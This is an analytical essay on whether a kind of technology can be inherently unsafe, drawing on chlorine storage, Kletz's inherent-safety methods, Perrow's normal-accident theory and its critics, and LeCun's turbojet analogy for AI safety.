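# Can a system be inherently unsafe? Judging the risk of a technology and the risk of its engineering

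## What hazard, risk and safety mean, and the levels at which a system is judged

Calling a technology inherently unsafe means that the danger belongs to the technology itself, so good engineering can reduce it but never remove it. People have said this of nuclear power, chemical plants, certain weapons and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The usual reply is that harm comes from particular machines, run by particular people in particular places, and that a better machine might not have caused it. The two sides often misunderstand each other because they use "danger", "risk" and "unsafe" for different things, and because one side is talking about a whole class of machines and the other about a single machine.

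### Hazard, risk and safety

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a toxic substance or stored energy, whether or not harm is likely. *Hazard*, an entry in the US Department of Energy's official definitions, includes sources of danger "without regard to the likelihood or credibility of accident scenarios", and however well people have guarded against the consequences. The definition in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), refers to an "intrinsic property or disposition" that can cause harm. HSE wrote in June 2025 that it was republishing the framework and did not intend to change the principles.

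Risk is how likely a harm is, combined with how bad it would be, for stated people over a stated time or amount of use. A figure such as "one in a million" is incomplete without a unit, such as per year or per journey, and a group of people, such as staff on site all day or a family a mile away. British law addresses hazard first, then risk. According to HSE's *Overview*, employers must identify what could cause injury, decide how likely and how serious the injury would be, and then eliminate the hazard or, where they cannot, control the risk.

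Others use "risk" more loosely. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists five common technical meanings, including an unwanted event, its cause, its probability and its statistical expectation value. "Lung damage is a risk" refers to the event, "that tank is a risk" to the cause, and "the risk is one in a thousand" to the probability. Safety engineers would call the tank a hazard.

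The expectation value multiplies probability by harm. A yearly chance of one in 1,000 of killing 50 people comes to 0.05 deaths a year, the same as a yearly one-in-20 chance of killing one person, though few regulators would treat the two alike. Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018), in *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, warn that expected consequences can be informative for large populations and for individual risk, "but not otherwise". They also gave up on finding a single definition of risk and offer seven.

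They define "safe" as "without unacceptable risk". This combines a fact about how large the risk is with a decision about how much risk a regulator or community will tolerate, called its tolerance level. HSE adds that people can tolerate a risk without finding it acceptable, living with it for the sake of some benefit and confident that somebody is controlling it properly. HSE will not tolerate some risks, whatever the benefit.

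The encyclopedia article *Safety Engineering* distinguishes absolute safety, the certainty that no harm will occur, from relative safety, where harm is unlikely but possible, and engineers can achieve only relative safety. Ordinary speakers seem to know this. *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* (Boholm, Möller and Hansson, 2015) found that people frequently use "safe" in the comparative, which lets them call one machine safer than another without implying that it is safe enough.

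### One tank of chlorine

Many waterworks kill germs with chlorine, which they store as a liquid under pressure and which turns to gas when it escapes. Anyone who breathes enough of the gas will injure their lungs. UKHSA's *Compendium of chemical hazards*, a guide from Britain's health security agency, says the gas also irritates the skin at high concentrations and the liquid can burn it. The hazard is this capacity to cause harm, which a one-ton tank of chlorine has wherever it is kept and however well it is protected.

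The risk depends on much more, including whether a failed valve releases liquid or vapour. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Supplemental Risk Management Program Guidance for Wastewater Treatment Plants* gives the release rate for liquid chlorine, in pounds per minute, as 3,140 times the area of the hole in square inches. If the hole is above the liquid and only vapour escapes, the multiplier is 190. A failed valve that leaves a quarter-inch hole therefore releases about 150 pounds a minute from the liquid space or about 9 from the vapour space. EPA then calculates how far downwind the gas stays above three parts per million, the concentration it uses to mark the edge of the danger. In a town in ordinary weather, that distance is 0.2 mile for the liquid leak and 0.1 mile for the vapour leak.

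A neighbouring school 300 yards downwind is within reach of the liquid leak but not of the vapour leak. In EPA's worst case, the whole ton escapes within ten minutes into calm, stable air, and the gas stays above the limit for 1.3 miles in a town and 3 miles in open country. Weather alone can greatly change how far the gas reaches. In open country, a leak of 150 pounds a minute reaches 0.6 mile on EPA's ordinary assumptions and 2.6 miles in the still air of the worst case.

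Staff can both cause leaks and stop them. The chlorine accidents reported to EPA include rust holes, faulty valves and leaking gaskets, but also a leak while someone was connecting a tank and a valve that someone removed in error. A leak of 9 pounds a minute releases 540 pounds in an hour, but only 45 if a crew closes it off in five minutes. (The hourly figure is an overestimate, because real vapour leaks slow down as the liquid cools.) At 150 pounds a minute, the tank is empty in under a quarter of an hour, so good training helps much less.

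The hazard has stayed the same throughout. It would shrink only if the works kept less chlorine or used something less toxic. HSE concedes that the line between a hazard and its circumstances is partly a matter of convenience. When a firm stores a flammable liquid, one could argue that the liquid is the "true hazard" and the storage merely a circumstance. HSE prefers to start from the storage because that draws attention to things the firm can change, such as how much of the liquid it keeps, or whether it keeps any.

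### The kind, the design and the context of use

A kind of system is a class of machines or processes that share a working principle, such as disinfecting water with chlorine. A design is one particular way of building such a system and its safeguards, for example a particular chlorine tank with its valves and the building around it. The context of use is the place, people, rules and other equipment around a design in operation, such as the site, its night shift and the school next door. "Is it safe?" can refer to any of the three, and people rarely say which they mean.

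A question about the kind asks for a verdict on chlorination as such. The difficulty is how unlike its members are. These are EPA's worst-case distances for the containers that treatment plants usually have:

| Container | Reach in open country | Reach in a town |
|---|---|---|
| 150-pound cylinder | 0.8 mile | 0.4 mile |
| One-ton cylinder | 3 miles | 1.3 miles |
| 17-ton tank truck | 12 miles | 5.8 miles |
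| 90-ton railcar | over 25 miles | 14 miles |

A yes-or-no answer about a whole kind of system has to cover both a village pump house with its cylinder and a city waterworks with a railcar in its siding. A public health official thinking of waterborne disease may well say yes, but a fire chief thinking of the railcar may not.

The question is easier to answer at the level of the design. Some plants keep their chlorine in a leak-tight building with a scrubber, a device that neutralises escaping gas. The building should contain many leaks that would spread from a tank in the open, but safeguards can fail in their own ways. EPA points out that if the pump for a scrubber's neutralising solution fails while the fan keeps running, the fan can blow the gas out of the room and make the release worse.

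Context can overturn a judgment based on the design alone, and some regulators write this into their rules. According to Contra Costa Health's *Applicability of Program Levels* (1998), a process in California can qualify for the lightest requirements if no public places lie within its worst-case reach and it has had no accident with certain off-site consequences in five years. An identical tank in a suburb would not qualify. The rules also depend on whom the regulator is trying to protect. The US process safety rules for workers start at 1,500 pounds of chlorine, while EPA's rules, which are meant to protect the public outside the fence, start at 2,500. A single one-ton tank holds 2,000 pounds, so it is covered by the workers' rules but not by EPA's.

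A town council could therefore consistently hold that chlorination is good practice, that its own tank is a poor example of it, and that the tank endangers hardly anybody where it stands. If someone builds a school next door, the council has to change only its judgement of the site.

A similar case arose at Runcorn, in north-west England, where a developer wanted to build 545 homes near a chemical plant that has operated since 1833. HSE advises councils on building near major hazards, and formally either "advises against" a scheme or "does not advise against" it. It warned against this one in the strongest terms it could. Halton Council's planners approved the homes anyway, according to the BBC's *Public inquiry into homes near chemical plant plan*. The government took over the decision, and in March 2026 the housing minister, Matthew Pennycook, refused permission. The homes would have put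 more people within reach of the plant without changing the plant itself.

Pennycook, the minister, had no trustworthy risk figure to go on. In the decision letter from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (2026), he accepted a planning inspector's finding that the numerical evidence from all sides had serious limitations. The inspector regarded both HSE's and the council's risk zones as discredited. Nobody had validated the fluid-dynamics model, and the developer had not produced a full assessment of the possible accidents. The complex held smaller stocks than it once had, but the council had not changed the consents that govern what it may hold. Pennycook gave substantial weight to the new housing and the economic benefits, but refused permission because nobody had satisfactorily shown that the risk to future residents would not be significant. His decision puts the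 burden of proof on whoever wants to build, which is a defensible rule but not one that a calculation of risk could have supplied.

### Why a low probability is not enough

*Safe Design* (Hansson 2006) argues that good engineers keep working on safety even after they have calculated that the chance of an accident is small enough, and that they are right to do so. If "safe" meant only "unlikely to cause harm", they could stop at that point.

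The argument rests on decision theory's distinction between risk and uncertainty. A roulette player knows the odds, and so decides under risk. Someone choosing between two dinner parties decides under uncertainty, because they don't know the odds and may not even know everything that could happen. Engineering involves plenty of uncertainty. Engineers may know roughly how often a familiar component fails, but not how people will behave around a new one. Drivers with better brakes, for instance, have driven faster or braked later. Nor can anyone list in advance all the ways a new material or complex software might fail. It is also hard to see how a calculation could correct for the chance that it is itself wrong.

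Hansson finds this concern built into ordinary practice. Engineers prefer inherent safety, which means removing a hazard rather than guarding against it. They fit devices that shut a machine down when control fails, like the handle that stops a train if the driver falls asleep. They apply safety factors, so that a bridge with a factor of two should bear twice the greatest load it will carry. Part of that margin covers variation in loads and materials, which statistics can describe at least roughly. The rest covers mistaken theory, unknown ways of failing and human error. Engineers also use several independent barriers. Sweden's plan for nuclear waste puts it in a copper canister, surrounds the canister with clay and buries both in deep rock. By the usual calculations, not all of these barriers are necessary, but the others are there in case the canister fails for a reason the calculations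 left out.

Hansson also imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The estimated chance of sinking is so small that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save, and the same money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and an error may lead to disaster. The builders of the *Titanic* trusted its watertight compartments and gave it lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

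People can assign a probability to any event, but when they have almost no evidence, the number mostly reflects their own attitudes. On one interpretation that Aven and colleagues describe, a person's probability for an event is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one unit if the event happens. Anyone can name such a price, even for "our calculation is wrong". OPSS, Britain's product safety regulator, takes a similar approach when data are lacking and calls for an expert's estimate of the likelihood. It also requires the reasons for the estimate and a statement of how uncertain it is, which suggests that the estimate alone is not enough. *Safety and decision-making* (2006), a doctoral thesis from Hansson's institute in Stockholm, accordingly includes uncertainty about our knowledge in the concept of safety.

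Cost seems to me the harder problem for Hansson's position. The chance of an error in the risk calculation is a reason to carry lifeboats, but it is equally a reason to carry a second set, and *Safe Design* gives no rule for when to stop. The argument is still enough to rule out the simple definition. A system is safe, for stated people in a stated context, when its risk is below the tolerance level and its builders have also provided for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

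### What the dispute is about

The word "inherently" suits a hazard, which is a property of the thing itself, but "unsafe" is a judgement about risk, which varies with factors such as the valve, the wind and the staff. So it is an open question whether a kind of system, as opposed to one design or one site, can coherently be called "inherently unsafe".

If it does, what evidence could support a risk figure for the kind? For a single design, engineers can trace how its parts might fail and estimate how often they will, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. For a kind, someone would have to count accidents among the machines built so far, many of them old designs in very different places, or find a reason to expect the same fault in future designs.

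People answer these questions differently according to where they think danger lies. Some place it in the kind of system, and hold that certain technologies bring serious danger to every design that uses them. Others place it in the engineering, and hold that a kind of system supplies only hazards, while the quality of the particular design determines how much risk those hazards pose. A third group places it in the whole system in use, where the machine, operators, managers, rules and surroundings together produce accidents. A fourth group holds that a risk is high or low only in comparison with the risk of an alternative, such as the human being who does the job now.

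## The view that danger lies in the kind of system

Trevor Kletz and Charles Perrow made the best-known arguments that some technologies are seriously dangerous in every design. Kletz, a chemist who spent 38 years at the British company ICI, attributed the danger to the substances a plant contains, while Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, attributed it to how the plant's parts interact. Engineers can often do without a dangerous substance, but the connections between parts are harder to give up because they are usually part of what makes the plant worth running.

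### Flixborough

In 1974 a chemical plant at Flixborough, in England, leaked a cloud of flammable vapour, which exploded. The explosion killed 28 people and injured over a hundred, according to Ohio University's *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's main book. Perrow points out in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* that the explosion happened on a Saturday, when few workers were in the plant and most of the townspeople were away shopping.

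The leak came from a bypass pipe, and Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, have no doubt that its poor engineering was the main cause. Better bypasses would address that cause, but Kletz, who was ICI's technical safety adviser and contributed to a government inquiry into the wider implications, asked why there had been so much liquid to leak.

The plant reacted cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, with oxygen. Only a little of it reacted on each pass, so pumps sent the rest round again. Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, calls these repeat trips "free rides". If a twentieth of the liquid reacts on each pass, twenty tons have to go through for every ton that reacts, whereas if half reacts, two tons are enough. Many plants of this type therefore hold large amounts of flammable liquid, under pressure and above its normal boiling point. When the liquid escapes, it turns into vapour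 and spray.

Kletz concluded that the best way to make such a plant safer was to convert more of the liquid on each pass, so that the plant held less of it. He set out the idea in a 1978 article, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", as Flavell-While recounts in the profile *Trevor Kletz*. Nobody can list every way a plant might leak, but the amount of liquid inside limits how bad any leak can be, even one that nobody foresaw.

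### Kletz's methods

The first method is to use less of a hazardous material. Many reactions are slow, so engineers run them in a large vessel, but a long thin tube can sometimes replace the vessel. Kletz reports that, in theory, a pipe five centimetres across can carry 20,000 tonnes a year. If the pipe breaks, its width limits the leak, which an operator can stop by closing a valve.

Another approach is to substitute a safer material. Waterworks can control the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid, which corrodes equipment and is harmful if it spills. Operators cannot overdose the water with carbon dioxide, because the excess will not dissolve. Substitution may reduce performance. One way to purify helium is to pass it over very cold carbon, which can explode if it takes up enough oxygen. Silica gel purifies helium less efficiently but cannot burn.

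Where a plant has to keep the dangerous material, engineers can hold it under milder conditions, such as a lower temperature, concentration or pressure. Murphy and Ackroyd count this among the changes that would have made the Flixborough explosion much less severe. Far less of the cyclohexane would have turned to vapour if it had been below its normal boiling point.

The last method is to simplify. In one plant, two people had to work a pair of valves on different floors. Moving one valve next to the other removed the chance of a misunderstanding between them. Kletz applied the same thinking to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after a seal failed between two sections of a booster rocket. Engineers improved the seal, but Kletz asked whether the rocket had to be built in sections.

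These methods differ from both active and passive protection. A water spray against fire is active because someone or something has to turn it on. Fire insulation is passive because it doesn't have to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. For fire, Kletz applies the word "inherent" only to a material that cannot burn.

### Bhopal

In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant at Bhopal, in India, released a cloud of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, over the homes around it. Perrow puts the deaths at between 4,000 and 10,000. The plant had safeguards, but *Normal Accidents*, a 1985 book review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, describes a scrubber that did not operate because the gas pressure exceeded its design limits. A water spray worked but reached only a hundred feet, and the gas floated about thirty feet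 above it. Buses were available for an evacuation, but everyone forgot them in the crisis.

MIC was an intermediate, made in one step and used up in a later one. Kletz calls stocks of such intermediates "convenient but not essential". To use less, the plant could have made MIC only as fast as the next step consumed it, so that the only MIC on site was in the equipment between the two steps. Substitution would have meant making a pesticide by a route that didn't involve MIC. If some stock had to remain, milder conditions would have meant keeping it cold or dilute so that it evaporated slowly. Simplifying would have meant fewer pipes and valves on the tank through which something could get in or out. The first method would have reduced the danger most, because with almost no MIC on site, the height of the water curtain would hardly have mattered.

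After the disaster, Union Carbide and other companies greatly reduced their stocks of MIC and similar chemicals, which suggests that they had never needed most of what they stored. Kletz doubted that the people involved at Union Carbide had ever heard of his idea, although engineers had discussed it for years.

The number of lives the idea has saved is harder to estimate. Flavell-While reports that ICI's fatal accident rate fell from 7 deaths per 100 million working hours in 1968 to 2.5 in 1982, and that deaths from process risks, four of the original seven, almost disappeared. But Kletz published the idea only in 1978, and throughout those years he was also circulating accident reports and pressing managers to learn from them, so the figures reflect all of that work.

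The industry was also slow to adopt Kletz's methods. Higee, a compact rotating device that can replace a distillation column, could halve the cost of distillation equipment and greatly reduce the amount of liquid in it, but few companies bought one. Managers distrusted rotating machinery, and because distillation was a small part of a project's cost, the saving did not seem worth the risk of a delay. Kletz also accepted that his alternatives have hazards of their own, such as Higee's additional moving parts.

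Kletz's work therefore supports only a limited version of the view that danger lies in the kind of system. The hazard comes with the material, whoever runs the plant, but making pesticides does not require a large tank of MIC. A hazard belongs to a whole kind of system only if nobody can get the product without it. Nuclear power comes closer to meeting that condition, and Kletz acknowledged that the "inherently safer" reactors then under development would inevitably produce radioactive by-products.

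### Three Mile Island and the normal accident

Perrow's theory began with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Perrow describes it in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) as a series of small faults. A faulty valve let water into a system that purifies the plant's feedwater, and the main feedwater pumps stopped. Backup pumps started, but their water could not get through because someone had left two valves closed after a routine test. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut while cooling water drained away.

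Emergency pumps began to inject more water. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core, and steam was distorting the readings they did have. One vessel seemed to be overfilling, which could damage the plant, so they cut the injection back, as they had been trained to do. More than half of the core melted. Nobody saw what was wrong until a newcomer arrived about two hours into the accident. Perrow counts four failures and says the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

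Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued 1999) attributes such events to two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity. Interactions are complex when nobody planned them, or when operators cannot see them or understand them in time. Such interactions arise where unrelated parts are close together, where one component serves several others, or where people must infer what is happening from indirect readings.

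Perrow illustrates this with an oil tanker that scraped a submerged wreck near New Orleans. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. The designers had not connected the tank to the engine room, but oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat and leaked around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

The other property is tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part quickly reaches the others and nobody can pause the process while they think. The steps have to follow a fixed order, there is little slack, and any backup has to be in place beforehand. The two properties can occur separately, as some of Perrow's own examples show:

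| | Mostly linear interactions | Many complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities |

A university is full of unexpected interactions, but a dean can reverse a bad decision the following term. If part of a dam fails, the failure spreads and may be impossible to stop, but everyone can see what is happening.

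Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable starts from the fact that designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies all fail now and then. In a large plant, several small faults will sometimes be present together. A plant with 1,000 valves has 499,500 possible pairs of faulty valves and about 166 million possible sets of three. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but designers cannot check them all, so some dangerous ones will have no safeguard and will not be covered in training. When one occurs, the operators mistake it for something familiar and act accordingly. In a tightly coupled system, the damage spreads before they have the time to discover their mistake that a loosely coupled system would give them.

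Perrow calls the result a system accident, or a "normal" accident. By "normal" he means a characteristic of the system, not how often accidents happen. He gives the example of death, which is normal for us even though "we only do it once".

That leaves a gap in the argument. Suppose that each of 400 plants has one chance in 10,000 of a system accident every year. Over 25 years, the chance of at least one accident is about 63 percent. If the yearly chance is one in a million, it is about 1 percent. In both cases an accident is inevitable if the plants run for long enough, but only the first gives much reason to worry about the next 25 years. Perrow did give a rate in 1981, when he expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents in the next 400 plant-years, or one for every 25 plant-years. Unlike the claim that accidents are inevitable, that rate can be checked against the record.

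### Why more safeguards may not help

Perrow argues that each added safeguard brings more parts, which can fail, affect the parts around them and confuse the operators. His best example is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, which partly melted in 1966. An advisory safety committee had insisted on an extra piece of zirconium sheet, which never appeared on the blueprints. According to Ohio University, the flowing coolant tore the sheet loose and carried it to where it blocked the cooling of the fuel. Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation Seeking Safety Doing Harm* (1987), made the same complaint about regulators who added safety devices wherever they could, since each new device interacts with the rest of the plant.

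Backups also protect less than simple arithmetic suggests. If two seals each fail once in 100 launches, and they fail independently, both will fail once in 10,000. But if cold weather stiffens both, two seals may be little safer than one on a cold day. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, say that something like this happened with *Challenger*. The first seal's failure caused the second to fail, and NASA had launched partly because it trusted the backup.

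Better management faces a dilemma too. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because an improvised action in one place can upset everything else. But when a system is also complex, the people close to the equipment need freedom to act, because only they can make sense of an unexpected fault. Perrow doubts that any organisation can fully provide both.

### Can engineers design the connections out?

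Kletz would answer that engineers should simplify the plant. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) make this the centre of their case against Perrow in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They accept what he says about backups but object that he considers no other remedy. Removing a hazard, or separating two parts that affect each other, makes a plant safer and often simpler.

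Perrow accepts that some systems can be made simpler or less tightly coupled. His examples include the jet engine, which is simpler than the piston engine, and air traffic control, which became less tightly coupled once rules kept aircraft further apart. His point is that such changes can make a system less efficient. A chemical plant saves fuel by using waste heat from one step to warm another, but this also ties the two steps together. American utilities scaled up a compact naval reactor for economy, while Canada's reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving but far less efficient. So Perrow's claim about a kind of system has to be that no design can remove enough of these connections and still be worth building. That is partly a claim about economics, so whether it is true could change from one decade to the next.

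One of the connections in a reactor does come from the kind of system it is. After the chain reaction stops, the fuel in every power reactor goes on producing heat, on much the same timetable, and something has to carry that heat away. Kletz puts it at about 6 percent of full power after a shutdown. The design determines how hard the heat is to remove. At Three Mile Island the core sat only slightly below the steam generators and steam collected in loops of pipe, so water could not circulate by convection. Kletz reports that better layouts can remove heat equal to 25 percent of full power without a pump. By his definition this is passive safety rather than inherent safety, since the heat is still there, but it loosens the coupling that Perrow considered dangerous.

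### Abandon, restrict or improve

Perrow wanted to ban only some of the technologies in the dangerous corner of his table. He charted technologies by their potential for catastrophe, including catastrophes from ordinary failures, and by the cost of doing without them. According to Ohio University's summary, he would abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which have great potential for catastrophe and, in his view, affordable alternatives. He would restrict some marine transport and DNA research, where the risks are somewhat lower or the alternatives more expensive. He would tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road travel.

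Perrow's conclusions depend a great deal on whom he counted. He divides victims into operators, users such as passengers, bystanders, and future generations. For this exercise he left out operators, on the ground that bystanders and the unborn have less choice and less to gain. That helps to explain why he placed mining, which has killed many miners, among the technologies to tolerate. He also left out ordinary pollution, because it is not an accident, while suggesting "safe coal-fired plants" as one alternative to nuclear power. Someone who counted the deaths from coal smoke might sort the energy sources differently.

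The sorting also depends on guesses about the worst case. Perrow expected accidents at chemical plants to kill "in the hundreds, normally, rather than the thousands". His book came out in 1984, and the chemical plant accident at Bhopal killed thousands that December. The *Columbia* review notes that Perrow admits the balancing is "impressionistic", which makes it a weak basis for closing an industry.

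### The high-reliability reply

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others thought Perrow was too pessimistic. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few disasters, including two US Navy aircraft carriers and the American air traffic control system. These organisations trained constantly, learned from small failures and gave safety a high priority. They also used redundancy with apparent success. On a carrier, for example, at least three people share control over the setting of the gear that catches a landing aircraft. They also seemed to have escaped Perrow's dilemma, since the Navy has a strict chain of command but lets even the lowest-ranking sailor call off a landing.

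Dulac and colleagues find two faults with this evidence. By Roberts's definition, an organisation is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not, and it is hard to think of one that would not qualify. The cases also fall outside the part of Perrow's table where he expected accidents. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so controllers have time to correct mistakes. The researchers studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights or send them elsewhere. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that the people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. On this reading, the studies found that loosely coupled and well-understood systems were safe, as Perrow would have predicted.

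The sailor who stops a landing illustrates the difference. Leveson and colleagues observe that the sailor can only call a landing off, and that an aircraft that goes round again is almost always safe. The operators at Three Mile Island had no such safe option. The reactor had already shut down, but its fuel was still producing heat, and both too little water and too much appeared dangerous.

The high-reliability studies still show that good organisation can make hazardous work much safer, but not that it can do so in the systems Perrow had in mind.

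### Sagan's near misses

The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to decide between the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by examining accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces, a harder case because the organisations had every reason to be careful. Perrow reports that Sagan tested both theories against these events and found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective, and the organisations often failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lessons, partly because each had its own interests to protect. Sagan later argued that extra safety devices may do more harm than good.

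No nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, which is the obvious objection to this view. Leveson and colleagues say that Sagan's stories can be read as proof of luck or as proof of how well the defences worked. They count about sixty years without an accidental detonation, but that record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the chance of an accidental detonation had been 5 percent every year, there would still have been almost a 5 percent chance of getting through sixty years without one. The record makes a yearly chance above 5 percent unlikely, but it is quite consistent with a chance of 1 or 2 percent, which would still be alarming.

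Sagan's evidence counts most strongly against the idea that organisations reliably learn from near misses when the stakes are high. It is less clear support for Perrow's original theory, which was about complexity and coupling, because rivalry and self-protection can also stop an organisation learning from an accident in a simple system.

### Hopkins and the problem of testing

Hopkins (1999) argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that attempts to add group interests and power to the theory in fact replace it, and that the theory itself applies to very few accidents, rests on ill-defined concepts and has little use for policy. Perrow's own estimates confirm the point about scope. About a tenth of the 3,000 or so events that American nuclear plants reported each year were accidents, and 5 to 10 percent of those were system accidents, which makes at most 30 a year, or 1 percent of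 the reports. Perrow can answer that rare accidents matter if they are the catastrophic ones.

A more serious problem is that Perrow never gave a way to measure complexity or coupling. He conceded in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote that he may have placed some systems on the chart partly by knowing how often they had accidents. By that reasoning, if air traffic control has few accidents, it "must" be loosely coupled. A chart made that way cannot be evidence that coupling causes accidents.

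Perrow also gives each industry a single position. Yet his own account of Three Mile Island shows how much designs differ within one industry. The steam generators there could boil dry in two or three minutes, while those in two designs from other firms would take 15 and 30 minutes. A nuclear plant where operators have half an hour to respond is much more loosely coupled than one where they have three minutes.

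Some attempts to refute the theory from accident rates are also weak. Leveson and colleagues object that oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents, although Perrow puts manufacturing among the safer systems. But Perrow's classification places chemical plants close to nuclear plants. They also cite mining, which is dangerous despite being fairly simple. Perrow would reply that most mining accidents are ordinary failures of a single component, which the theory does not try to explain. A fair test would measure the complexity of many plants first and count their system accidents afterwards. Perrow says that a 1999 study of the petroleum industry by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker measured complexity and coupling and supported the theory. This is encouraging, but a single study of one industry is limited support for a theory about every dangerous technology.

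Even with good measurements, someone would have to decide which accidents were "normal" and which were preventable, and hindsight makes that difficult. *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) questions whether even Three Mile Island qualifies. In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake with the emergency pumps. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, urged the company to warn its customers, but their memo was still circulating within the company when Three Mile Island failed. This looks like bad management, but Perrow answers that the industry produces far more warnings than anyone can act on, and that the important ones stand out only afterwards. The company issued new instructions after the accident, but within months they proved dangerous at another plant, and it went back to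 something close to the old ones.

In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) says that the later disasters at Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima were not normal accidents, because the people in charge had not tried hard to be safe. He calls Fukushima "an accident waiting to happen". His earlier encyclopedia article gave a similar remark as an example of judging in retrospect. Safety inspectors had passed a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia as very safe, then described it in almost the same words as Perrow's about Fukushima after it leaked.

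After these concessions, the theory no longer explains the worst industrial disasters of the last half-century. Perrow still wanted existing nuclear plants abandoned because of their potential for catastrophe, but that conclusion no longer depends on complexity or coupling. It rests only on a very large hazard and the expectation that some of the companies in charge of it will be careless. Whether that justifies abandoning the plants depends on how likely the carelessness is and how much harm it can do.

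## The view that danger lies in the engineering

An engineer might reply to Perrow that carelessness and bad design are correctable faults of particular companies and machines. A steam boiler with a weak seam and no relief valve can kill everyone in a factory, while a sound one can heat a school for decades. Both contain the same hazard, hot water under pressure. On this view, whether almost any powerful machine is deadly or acceptable depends on how well people build it.

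People who hold this view can accept that some kinds of system have larger hazards than others, but they deny that the size of the hazard determines how much risk the best design would pose. They consider it premature to call a kind of system inherently unsafe on the basis of early accidents, which are evidence about early designs, because the claim covers every possible design, including those nobody has drawn yet.

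### LeCun's turbojet

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist, applies this argument to artificial intelligence. In 2023 he said that people fear AI because they cannot imagine how anyone could make it safe. He said that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because turbojets did not exist, but they became "incredibly reliable and safe" (NDTV, *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity*).

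LeCun develops the point in the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*. Anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a jet engine to explode, he says, but designing a reliable one takes real expertise. A long list of imagined disasters is therefore weak evidence that no design could avoid them. He also thinks the usual disaster story, in which someone switches on a superintelligent machine and it immediately escapes control, gets the process wrong. He compares this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and putting a thousand people on it without a test flight. Airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning, and he expects the same of AI.

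LeCun's argument is a good answer to anyone who says that AI must be dangerous because nobody can yet say how to control it, but it gives much less reason to think that AI will be safe. In October 1930 the British airship R101 crashed in France and killed 48 people, and Britain gave up building airships. An airship enthusiast could have made the same argument that year, and could even have named an improvement, replacing the hydrogen with helium. But airships never became a normal way to travel, partly because aeroplanes improved faster. LeCun chose a technology that people did make safe, and examples chosen that way cannot show how often new technologies turn out well.

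LeCun sometimes goes further than his argument allows. In July 2025, in a conversation published as Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as your next jetliner was to blow up. He was judging a whole kind of system favourably before anyone had a design to examine. If the lack of a design makes it too early to call advanced AI dangerous, it is also too early to call it safe. LeCun has not softened since. By May 2026 he had left Meta, and Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports him calling talk of extinction "extremely destructive" as well as wrong.

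He has in mind a design quite different from today's language models. Engineers would give a system an objective and a set of guardrails, and would build it so that it could not produce an action that broke the guardrails. He admits that choosing them is "not a solved problem", but he thinks it is feasible and compares it to writing laws for people. The comparison is not very reassuring, because people are good at finding loopholes in laws. In Kletz's terms, the guardrails would also be protection rather than inherent safety, since the system behind them would be just as capable.

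### What happened to the risk of flying

LeCun is right about the aircraft. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT published a paper in 2024 on the chance that a passenger who boards a commercial flight will be killed. They count deliberate attacks as well as accidents. MIT News' *Study* gives their worldwide results:

| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
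| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk of flying has fallen by about 7 percent a year, which halves it every decade, and flying was about 39 times safer in the last period than in the first. The risk keeps falling, although Barnett remarks that one might have expected it to level off. This is a problem for Perrow, who put aircraft in the same corner of his table as nuclear plants.

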